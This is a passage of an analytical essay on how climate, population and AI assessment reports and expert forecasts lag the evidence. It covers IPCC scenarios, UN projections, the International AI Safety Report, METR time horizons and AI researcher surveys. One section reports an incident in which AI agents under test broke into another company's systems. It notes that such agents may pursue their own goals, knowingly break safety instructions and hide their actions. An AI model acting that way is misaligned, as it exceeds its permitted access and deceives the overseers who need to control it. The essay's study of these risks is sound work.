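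Although the new high scenario has lower emissions than the old one, warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 because the climate may respond more strongly than scientists' central estimate, according to IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*. This weakens the case for keeping the old scenario as a warning, since modellers can now study a dangerously hot world without assuming an implausible amount of coal use. Pielke notes that the designers intend the new high scenario for exploration, not as a reference case. Researchers may still use it as a reference case, as they did with RCP8.5.

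PBL's *New Global Climate Scenarios* explains that the lowest scenario has also moved up and no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C. In the previous set, emissions started falling steeply around 2020, but actual emissions did not. The old range was therefore out of date at both ends, too pessimistic about coal and too optimistic about how soon governments would act.

Nine years passed between Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's critique and the new scenario set, and the first full IPCC report to use that set will come out in 2028 at the earliest. The IEA can drop a growth assumption the following year, but IPCC authors depend on scenarios that hundreds of researchers have already built into their studies. Old assumptions therefore stay in the literature long after energy analysts have abandoned them.

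### A smaller and earlier population peak

The United Nations publishes new population projections every two or three years. Its central projection rose in the early 2010s and has since fallen.

| Edition | Population in 2100 (billions) | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 10.1 | after 2100 |
| 2013 | 10.9 | after 2100 |
| 2015 | 11.2 | after 2100 |
| 2017 | 11.2 | after 2100 |
| 2019 | 10.9 | about 10.9 billion, around 2100 |
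| 2022 | 10.4 | 10.4 billion, in the 2080s |
| 2024 | 10.2 | 10.3 billion, in the mid-2080s |

The United Nations' latest projection of world population in 2100 is 700 million lower than its projection a decade earlier (United Nations, 2024). Dawn's *World population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s, United Nations says* (2024) attributes the early peak partly to lower birth rates in some of the largest countries, especially China. The projected peak of 10.3 billion was still current in July 2026, when Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) reported it.

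Three downward revisions in a row are weak evidence of under-reaction, particularly after two upward ones, but the UN's method gives more reason to suspect it. UN demographers start each edition from the latest birth rates, and for countries where these are very low they generally project a partial recovery. If birth rates keep falling instead, they start the next edition from a lower point and project another recovery. The IEA's solar projections went wrong in a similar way, combining an up-to-date starting point with an old assumption about what would follow.

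Some researchers no longer assume that falling birth rates will level off. APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* reports that Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick examined data for 236 countries since 1950 and found birth rates falling in 219 of them, with no sign of levelling off in any. They calculate that the world population will peak at about 9 billion by 2056 if the trend continues. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) describes a similar case, with a peak of 8.9 billion by 2053.

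These estimates carry the opposite risk, because birth rates can't fall for ever and a trend may end without warning, as the coal boom did. However, most of the people who will be alive in 2050 have already been born, so the population peak depends largely on births over the next few decades, and the evidence so far suggests that the UN's figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

An outdated growth assumption can bias a report in either direction, depending on its subject. Underestimating solar power makes an energy outlook too cautious about clean technology. In an emissions scenario, the same mistake leads to an overestimate of coal use, which makes the climate projections based on it too alarming. Errors in population projections have less predictable effects, as two high-emissions scenarios in the Sixth Assessment show. SSP3-7.0 assumes more than 12 billion people in 2100, so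 lower birth rates make it less plausible. SSP5-8.5 assumes only about 7 billion people, who are rich and burn a great deal of coal, so a smaller population does not rule it out.

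## How assessment reports on AI have kept up with AI

The International AI Safety Report is the closest equivalent in AI to an IPCC assessment, but its writers work much faster. Governments commissioned it at a summit in Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. It covers general-purpose AI, which means systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots. Both full editions came out about two months after their evidence cutoffs, compared with six months for the IPCC's last report on physical science.

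### The interim and first editions

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) took six months to write for its interim edition of May 2024. Its 75 contributors, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations, could not agree about the pace of progress. Some thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, and others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. The summary gives both views, and the edition has a separate page for differing views.

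The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), published in January 2025, had 96 contributors, and they still disagreed. It told policymakers that AI progress in the coming months and years could be anything from slow to extremely rapid.

Much of the speed comes from how the reports are produced. Governments nominate experts to comment on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the text, so there is no line-by-line approval to schedule. Without it, the reports may lack some of the legitimacy that approval gives the IPCC's reports. An official from the US Department of Commerce sat on the advisory panel for the first edition. The second edition's list of nominating countries includes China and the United Kingdom but not the United States, where companies develop most of the leading models.

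### The o3 results

Work on the first edition of the International AI Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced test scores for o3, a model it had not yet released.

| Test | What it contains | o3's announced score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | unpublished mathematics problems, some at research level | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | real faults in software for the model to repair | 72% |
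| AIME 2024 | a mathematics competition for strong US school students | 97% |
| ARC-AGI | visual puzzles that test abstract reasoning | 76%, or 88% with far more computing power |

When the makers of FrontierMath released it earlier in 2024, the best systems had solved under 2% of it.

Rewriting the edition would have meant consulting 96 people again. Bengio instead put a Chair's note at the front, under his own name, with a chart comparing o3's scores with those of earlier models. He wrote that o3 outperformed many, but not all, human experts on some of the tests, and that it had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that he and many others had "thought was out of reach until recently". He took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate.

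The note also explained why. OpenAI had let the model use more computing power on each problem, a technique known as inference scaling, and this seemed to overcome some earlier limits. The technique makes a model expensive to run, but Bengio pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek was already lowering the cost with R1, a model released that January. Some of the note's evidence was therefore only weeks old, while the evidence after it in the edition dated from the cutoff or earlier.

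Bengio left the risk assessments unchanged. He told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote the assessments, and that there was no evidence yet about o3's real-world effects. Readers had to work out for themselves what a stronger model meant for, say, the chapter on cyberattacks.

The note took a risk by relying on a company's claims about a product that outsiders could not yet use. The 2018 ocean-heat study had at least passed peer review before other scientists found its errors. Later independent results on two of the tests were lower than the company's or matched them only after months. On FrontierMath, the research group Epoch AI measured about 25% for GPT-5, which OpenAI released eight months after announcing the same score for o3. On SWE-bench Verified, the best result in Epoch's data was still between 60 and 70% in mid-2025. These gaps suggest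 that the note was a better guide to the direction of progress than to its exact level, but they do not prove that OpenAI exaggerated, because testers give models different tools and amounts of computing power. Bengio was right about the direction, since most leading developers were using inference scaling within a year.

### Updates between editions

In October 2025 the team published a short Key Update on capabilities, the first update since the first edition appeared nine months earlier. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave the reason in the title of *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. In the foreword to the update, Bengio wrote that significant changes can occur within months and sometimes weeks.

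Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, gave these figures:

| Measure | Earlier result | Result in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in over 100 fields | under 5% for models released in early 2024 | about 26% |
| SWE-bench Verified | almost 0% in early 2024, about 40% in late 2024 | over 60% |
| 50% time horizon | 18 minutes a year earlier | over 2 hours |

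The second edition relies heavily on the time horizon. To measure it, METR, a research organisation in California, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent is an AI system that can plan and use tools with little supervision. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve of the agents' success rate against the time people take. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. The 80% time horizon is much shorter because it requires greater reliability.

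Bengio and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt the figures. Models may have seen test questions during training, and one analysis found that up to 35% of the text of some SWE-bench problems appeared word for word in models' output. In another study, scores fell by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. On a coding test designed to exclude questions models had already seen, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. These were fair reasons to doubt how capable the models were, but weaker reasons to doubt how fast they were improving, because memorised questions cannot easily explain why agents were completing tasks several times longer than those they had completed a year earlier.

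A second Key Update (Bengio, Busch and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*) followed in November 2025. It covered risk management and technical safeguards and did not return to the pace of progress. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* quotes Bengio as wanting to give decision-makers timely updates "continually". The second edition came out in February 2026, and no further update or edition seems to have followed by early October.

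### The second edition and its verdict on the first

International AI Safety Report (2026), the press release from Bengio's office, dates the second edition to 3 February. More than 30 people wrote the edition, using evidence published before December 2025. Specialists commented on early drafts. The international panel, senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society then commented on the full draft. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose products the edition assesses.

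Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also judged the previous edition, which few assessment panels do so directly. They concluded that events since January 2025 had "largely remained consistent with the rapid AI progress trajectories" that edition described. They cited better scientific reasoning, agents that could carry out longer tasks, and hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data centre spending.

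The verdict is correct, but the first edition had allowed for anything from slow to extremely rapid progress, so almost any year would have matched part of it. By the verdict's account, 2025 fell towards the fast end, and this should have changed the outlook a little. Suppose a reader in January 2025 thought slow and rapid progress equally likely over the next few years, and suppose a year like 2025 was four times as probable if progress was going to be rapid. By Bayes' rule, the reader should have ended the year 80% confident in rapid progress. The second edition's range for 2030 still runs from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration. The IPCC eventually attached a probability to its climate sensitivity range, but neither edition of the Safety Report did so for the pace of progress, so readers can't tell whether the writers thought the fast end had become more likely.

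Two months of production also left some inconsistencies in the second edition. In one place, it projects that the computing power used to train the largest models will grow 125-fold by 2030, and in another, roughly 3,000-fold. At the edition's growth rate of five times a year, these figures correspond to three and five years of growth. Someone planning electricity supply would need to know which figure to use.

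### Half an hour, doubling every seven months

The second edition describes the pace of AI progress most clearly through the 80% time horizon, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with 80% reliability. Bengio and colleagues put it at about 30 minutes for software tasks, up from under 10 minutes a year before, and reported that it had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. If that trend continued, AI systems could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 (2027–2028 in another passage) and several days by 2030.

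According to the press release, the same systems could complete some tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours". Both statements are accurate, because the press release used the lower standard of success. A reader who saw only one of them would get a very different idea of what AI could do.

METR published *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) on 29 January, five days before the edition came out. It estimated that the 50% horizon was doubling every 131 days based on models released since 2023, and every 89 days based on those released since 2024. In May 2026 METR recorded an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

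That is 6.2 times the edition's 30 minutes, and 6.2 is 2.63 doublings. On the seven-month trend,

2.63 × 7 months = 18.4 months

Counting from the start of December 2025, the time horizon should have reached 3 hours 6 minutes in June 2027. METR recorded a horizon of that length 13 months earlier.

| Doubling time | When 30 minutes becomes 3 hours 6 minutes |
|---|---|
| 7 months (second edition) | June 2027 |
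| 131 days (METR, models since 2023) | November 2026 |
| 89 days (METR, models since 2024) | July 2026 |

The age of the evidence explains only a small part of the gap. In May 2026, the edition was five months past its cutoff. A reader who applied the formula for ageing figures with the published doubling time would have got about 50 minutes, less than a third of what METR measured. Using the 89-day doubling time would have given about 100 minutes.

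The 13 months is a rough figure because METR changed its set of tasks in January, so the two readings are not directly comparable. The change alone made some models look better. GPT-5's 50% horizon, for example, rose from just over two hours to about three and a half. In March, METR also corrected a fault that had inflated recent values by up to a fifth. If the new tasks had raised the edition's 30 minutes to 45, the seven-month trend would have reached 3 hours 6 minutes in February 2027, still nine months late.

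The set also contains few long tasks. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The 80% figure of 3 hours is well below that, but it comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks, and having few long tasks makes the whole curve less certain. A record-setting model also usually sits above the trend line because it is the record. All these problems affect how early the result was, but they are unlikely to account for more than a year.

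The October update is the best evidence that the panel could have known better in December. It reported a rise from 18 minutes to over 2 hours in a year, which is at least 2.7 doublings, or one every four and a half months. The panel still published a seven-month doubling time in February, which looks like under-reaction.

But the October figures were for 50% success. At 80% success, task length rose from just under 10 minutes to 30 in a year, which is one doubling in a little over seven months and fits the trend the report used. There was also a reason to prefer six years of data to one, since a burst of progress from a new training method may not last. A fairer criticism is that the report gave one doubling time when its evidence supported at least two. A second projection, with a four-month doubling time, would have put tasks of several hours in 2026, and governments could have planned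 for both.

The second edition's list of contents has no equivalent of the o3 note. METR's January estimates would have been a good subject for one.

### Four scenarios for 2030

The second edition gives policymakers four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. It also uses forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panels.

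| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | do some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | the speed of airliners, flat since about 1960 |
| Progress slows | useful assistants that can work on a computer but are poor at learning new skills | the discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | expert collaborators that complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer | the doubling of computing power on chips every two years |
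| Progress accelerates | match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and revise their own plans | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Each scenario has a stated cause. Progress stalls if larger training runs stop producing gains or investors lose patience. It slows if the methods that worked in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, fail to carry over to other work. It continues if developers find enough computing power and data and keep improving their methods. It accelerates if AI systems also start to contribute substantially to AI research.

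Bengio and colleagues described all four scenarios as plausible and found little agreement among experts about which was most likely. This makes the scenarios hard to score. Readers can treat any one of them as the default, as they could with the emissions scenarios that the IPCC published without probabilities.

Still, the first scenario has already become harder to believe. In it, the gains stop soon after 2025, and systems in 2030 can do "a range of tasks that would take humans hours". METR's measurement from May 2026 already fits that description, more than three and a half years before 2030. A stall could begin next year, but from a higher level than the OECD's analysts had in mind.

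The second scenario also looks somewhat less likely now, at least in software. If a month of work is 160 hours, getting there from 3 hours 6 minutes takes 5.7 more doublings. At seven months each, those would take 40 months, until September 2029. Even if the doubling time lengthened to almost ten months, systems would still reach month-long software tasks before the end of 2030. So on this measure, the third scenario now needs only a pace well below the recent one.

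This extrapolates far beyond anything METR has tested, and software is the easiest case for AI. METR's tasks have clear goals and checkable results, without the incomplete information and changing demands of most jobs. In the OECD's "slow" scenario, AI does well at structured reasoning but is poor at learning new skills, and it can handle physical tasks only in controlled settings such as factories. AI could complete long software tasks and still fit that description. Evidence from other occupations would better distinguish the second scenario from the third.

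The faster doubling times also don't show that the fourth scenario has begun. AI that speeds up AI research would shorten the doubling time, but so would a single improvement in training, such as the reasoning methods that spread after o3. Distinguishing these causes would require measuring how much of the research AI is doing and whether that makes the research faster. Bengio and colleagues found very little evidence on this when they wrote, and listed it among the main gaps.

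### An old edition in use

People were still presenting the second edition's findings to new audiences after its launch. The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, reporting on an event at Daystar University in Kenya, repeats in the present tense that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. A year's delay matters less for a figure like this than for findings about capabilities, because a government deciding whether to regulate a technology with hundreds of millions of users would probably decide the same way if it had a billion.

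Statements about what AI cannot do are riskier to repeat. The second edition has a table of tasks that most experts agreed were beyond current systems, including carrying out projects of several days alone and solving mathematics problems that need new insight. The table was careful, but it describes the end of 2025. A stated limit comes with no growth rate, so readers cannot adjust it for age as they could a time horizon.

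Lag is a much worse problem for a report that comes out every five years. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published reports in 2016 and 2021, and a third was due in 2026. Its 2021 report came out 14 months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 380-fold in five years, so figures for capabilities are of little use in such a report. The report can be useful on slower changes, such as how schools and courts come to depend on AI, and five years is long enough to see whether earlier hopes and fears came true.

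### The United Nations panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a broader body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, its members were chosen in February 2026. The 40 members published a preliminary report less than five months later, on 1 July, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva the following week.

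The page for the *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists seven areas, from AI science and the economy to human rights, culture and child safety. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report had already narrowed its scope to the most advanced systems, dropping subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly because the UN panel would cover the rest.

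The two bodies agree on the main points. The panel warned chiefly that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. Like the Safety Report, it also warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio says that AI is advancing faster than scientists can understand it. He co-chairs the panel and chairs the Safety Report, so the two bodies' agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

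The next annual report is due in time for a second meeting in May 2027. Between annual reports, the panel publishes thematic briefs on fast-moving issues. The first, released on 21 September 2026, covers a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The panel took about ten weeks to assess the incident and released the brief as an "advance unedited version" so that world leaders gathering in New York would have it.

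The brief shows how quickly an assessment of risk can change. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. In September, Bengio said in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that three conditions researchers had warned about had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

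Some of this change comes from differing definitions of loss of control. The Safety Report defines it as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The panel's broader definition covers any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People did stop the agents in July, so the incident does not meet the Safety Report's definition and does not clearly show that its February statement was wrong. But a reader who took that statement to mean that such agents were years away from breaking into another company's systems was proved wrong five months later.

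The speed of the brief also limits what it can establish. It rests on one incident, which the panel reads in two ways. The simpler reading is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, and the more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The first problem calls for better security, but if the second reading is right, security measures designed today may fail against agents that understand them. The panel supports the more serious reading by citing other research that found misaligned goals, which is reasonable, although much of the earlier evidence came from laboratory tests.

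Scientists' preference for restraint was visible at an event in New York on the day of the launch, where several panel members objected to recent public warnings that AI could kill everyone within a few years. One of them, Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said the truth was more nuanced than either extinction or no problem at all. Barral's employer sells AI, which gives her a reason to prefer calm besides the professional habit of restraint that Brysse and colleagues described. Ressa has no such interest, and she had warned in July that the risks were too high.

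Bengio asked for a distinction between what scientists know about the risks and what they can plausibly extrapolate, where experts still disagree. The brief follows this by treating the incident separately from possible future developments, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It does not predict a severe loss of control, and it does not take the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

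## How expert forecasts of AI progress have been revised

Neither full edition of the International AI Safety Report gave a probability for fast or slow progress. Other researchers have been asking AI experts for numerical forecasts since 2016. The experts usually underestimated how well AI would score on particular tests. Their forecasts of when machines will be able to do everything people can do have mostly moved earlier, but nobody can check those forecasts until such machines exist.

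### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a small research group in California, runs the longest series of surveys. It has invited authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times to estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will arrive. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and consider when HLMI will be feasible, not when people would adopt it. Some respondents instead estimate when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

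| Fielded | Responses | Response rate | Drawn from | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | two conferences | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | two conferences | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | six venues | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | six venues | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2016 results come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the 2023 results from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The latest come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. For 2022, AI Impacts' first report, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, gave 2059, while *Thousands of AI Authors* gives 2060, so a difference of about a year means little.

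Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each set and then average the curves. The dates come from this average, not from the middle respondent's answers. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90%, 45% and 15%. The average is 50%, so the pooled date is 2047, although two of the three think HLMI will probably come later. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting and combining the curves involve judgement calls.

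Between 2016 and the end of 2024, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that drop were due to the passage of time, and the other 19 came from forecasters moving the expected date earlier. Most of this revision happened in one step. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey of 296 researchers that found no significant change from 2016, and the expected date had barely moved by 2022. It then moved 12 or 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

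AI Impacts published its newest survey results in September 2026, 21 months after researchers answered the questions in December 2024, the month OpenAI announced o3. The comparable delay at the IPCC is about six months. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grew eightfold between the survey and its publication.

### The same future described in two ways

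In the latest survey, researchers expected machines to be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people 56 years after they can do every task better and more cheaply. The gap was 77 years in 2016, about 105 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation better and more cheaply.

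In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether researchers really expect people to have machines that outdo humans at everything and leave those machines mostly unused for generations. Slow adoption probably doesn't explain the difference between the answers, since both questions ask what is possible. A more likely explanation is that the word "occupation" makes people think of particular jobs. Before answering this version, respondents had to estimate when several specific occupations could be automated and think of one that would be among the last. Picturing a surgeon or a priest, for example, may have led them to give later dates.

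The surveyed researchers don't seem to have a settled date in mind for either high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or the automation of occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, attributes the gap between the two dates to framing. That gap is about three times as large as the whole revision of the HLMI date since 2016. The changes over time are more informative than the dates themselves, because almost all the questions have stayed the same, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Between 2016 and 2022, the date for occupations moved 26 years later, while the HLMI date hardly moved. Both dates have moved earlier since 2022.

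AI Impacts also asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. On its general question, the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the latest survey. This may reflect only a small change in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers, and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. When Portfolio pools three versions of the question, just 51% of respondents give at least 10%. Wording made as large a difference in 2023, when one version of the question had a median of 10% and the others had 5%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

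### Who answers

A survey's result can change because different people took part. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three conferences in 2018 and found that every forecast differed by conference to a statistically significant degree. Those at a meeting on human-level AI expected it sooner. AI Impacts expanded its survey from two conferences to six venues between 2022 and 2023, the same period in which its forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved most. New AI systems are the more likely cause of most of that shift, but the change of sample makes the size of the shift uncertain.

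Since then the sample may have become biased towards later dates. The leading AI companies publish less than they used to, so their researchers are probably under-represented, as AI Impacts acknowledges. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in 2025, in which the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies. The effect on a survey may be small. Suppose company researchers give a 60% chance of HLMI by 2042 and everyone else gives 40%. If the companies' share of respondents falls from 30% to 10%, the pooled probability drops from 46% to 42% even if no one changes their forecast.

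Company researchers see unreleased systems, but they have careers and often shares that depend on AI's success. Academics have their own reasons for caution. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, traces that caution to the "AI winters", when the field had a bad reputation because researchers had promised too much. This caution resembles the restraint that Brysse and colleagues described in climate science, except that AI researchers learned it from their own failed predictions. The essay also reports that it has become very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't manage soon.

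Surveying the same people again avoids the problem of changing samples. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, does this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, and superforecasters, who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In mid-2025, and again in April and May 2026, the panelists rated how much AI would change society by 2040 on a scale where credit cards rank 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9.

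The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a small upward revision among people who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their old answer, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

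### Benchmark forecasts that have come due

A benchmark is a fixed test for comparing AI systems, so a forecast of a benchmark score can be checked within a few years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts on various risks made short-term and long-term forecasts. The institute later scored the short-term forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to progress at least as fast as what happened.

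| Subject | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, problems from school mathematics competitions | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The median superforecaster expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The experts were closer than the superforecasters, but both groups underestimated progress on all four questions.

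The same improvement in language models lay behind all four misses, so they are not independent. Events with a 10% chance do happen, so the tournament results alone might have been bad luck. Later panels are more informative because their members could learn from these misses.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP's panelists forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that its median expert "is substantially underestimating" progress at the frontier. A quarter of the panel's superforecasters, however, had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

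In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizons. The best 80% horizon at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added the early version of Claude Mythos, with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts' median would be right only if the record rose by about 18 more minutes in the almost eight months left in the year.

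The experts seem to have relied on the long-run trend. From 20 April to the end of 2026 is 8.4 months, and with a doubling time of seven months

1.5 hours × 2^(8.4/7) = 3.4 hours

which is the experts' median. METR's 131-day doubling time would have given 5.8 hours. The writers of the International AI Safety Report had relied on the same slow trend in February.

The longer-term forecast looks harder to defend. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes just over 1.2 doublings, so the panel's medians imply one doubling about every seven months in 2026 and then one every three years or more. The IEA's solar projections showed a similar slowdown.

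Part of this slowdown may come from combining two medians, since the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. A careful forecaster would also allow for a halt in AI investment, or for METR running out of long tasks to test. Those risks justify a wide range of dates, but they would have to be very likely to move the median to 2030, later than the superforecasters' median of 2028.

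### How much fifteen problems can show

A benchmark forecast can miss by a wide margin even when AI has improved less than the scores suggest. A reader commenting on the institute's article pointed out that the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro had only 15 problems. When the panel made its forecasts, the four best models had each solved one problem (7%), but together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 later solved five (33%). If those five included the earlier three, the number of problems solved by at least one model rose only from three to five.

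Luck matters on such a short test, especially because the panel was forecasting a record. If six equally good models each have a 20% chance of solving any given problem, each has about a 16% chance of solving five or more out of 15. If their results are independent, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one of them does so, which would put the record at 33% or more even though no model's true ability is above 20%.

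Luck makes the result weaker evidence about AI's abilities, but it doesn't excuse the forecast. The panelists were predicting the best score, so they should have allowed for the chance that one model would do well by luck. Luck affects scores less on a longer test or across several tests, which is one reason the tournament's forecasting errors on MATH and MMLU matter more.

Critics may also focus selectively on the forecasts that missed. LEAP covers hiring, energy, medicine and many other topics, and forecasts that turn out roughly right seldom get news coverage. A full score for the panel would have to include every resolved question.

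### Forecasts that ran too fast

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over most AI research by the end of 2027. It projected that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairing real software, by mid-2025. The best score any developer had announced by then was about 75%.

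In early 2026, the group graded its predictions for 2025. It judged that most of its descriptive predictions were on track, but that measurable quantities had progressed at only about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would take 51 months, so events the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029. By then the group had also built a new model, whose forecast for the full automation of coding was about three years later than the old model's.

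Forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website open to the public, also moved later. The median date for the first general AI system went from about 2031 in early 2025 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus users, like the AI Futures Project, had expected general AI much sooner than most of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed.

The AI Futures Project has since reversed direction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November 2026 update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". (An intelligence explosion is very rapid progress caused by AI systems improving AI.) Within a year and a half, the group moved its forecast three years later and then most of the way back. That is the opposite of under-reaction and, if anything, suggests that the group read too much into a slow year.

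These cases show that some forecasters overestimated progress even on benchmarks, while the institute's panels were underestimating it. The panels' errors were larger. *AI 2027* predicted 85% and the result was about 75%, whereas the median expert on LEAP predicted a score for 2030 that a model reached within weeks.

### Whether the revisions show under-reaction

The case that expert forecasts lag the evidence is strongest for benchmarks. Forecasters underestimated progress in 2022, again in late 2025 and apparently again in spring 2026. By the last two rounds, anyone who followed AI knew that earlier forecasts had been too low. An efficient panel would have raised its estimates until it overestimated as often as it underestimated. The institute asked about different benchmarks, which rules out Nordhaus's test and makes it harder to tell whether the panelists revised too little each time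 or started from a constant bias.

Some of the error may come from taking the median. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. On whether AI will solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, the median expert gave 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. The median represents neither group and leaves out whatever the most optimistic quarter knows, just as an average of economists' forecasts makes too little use of each economist's private information.

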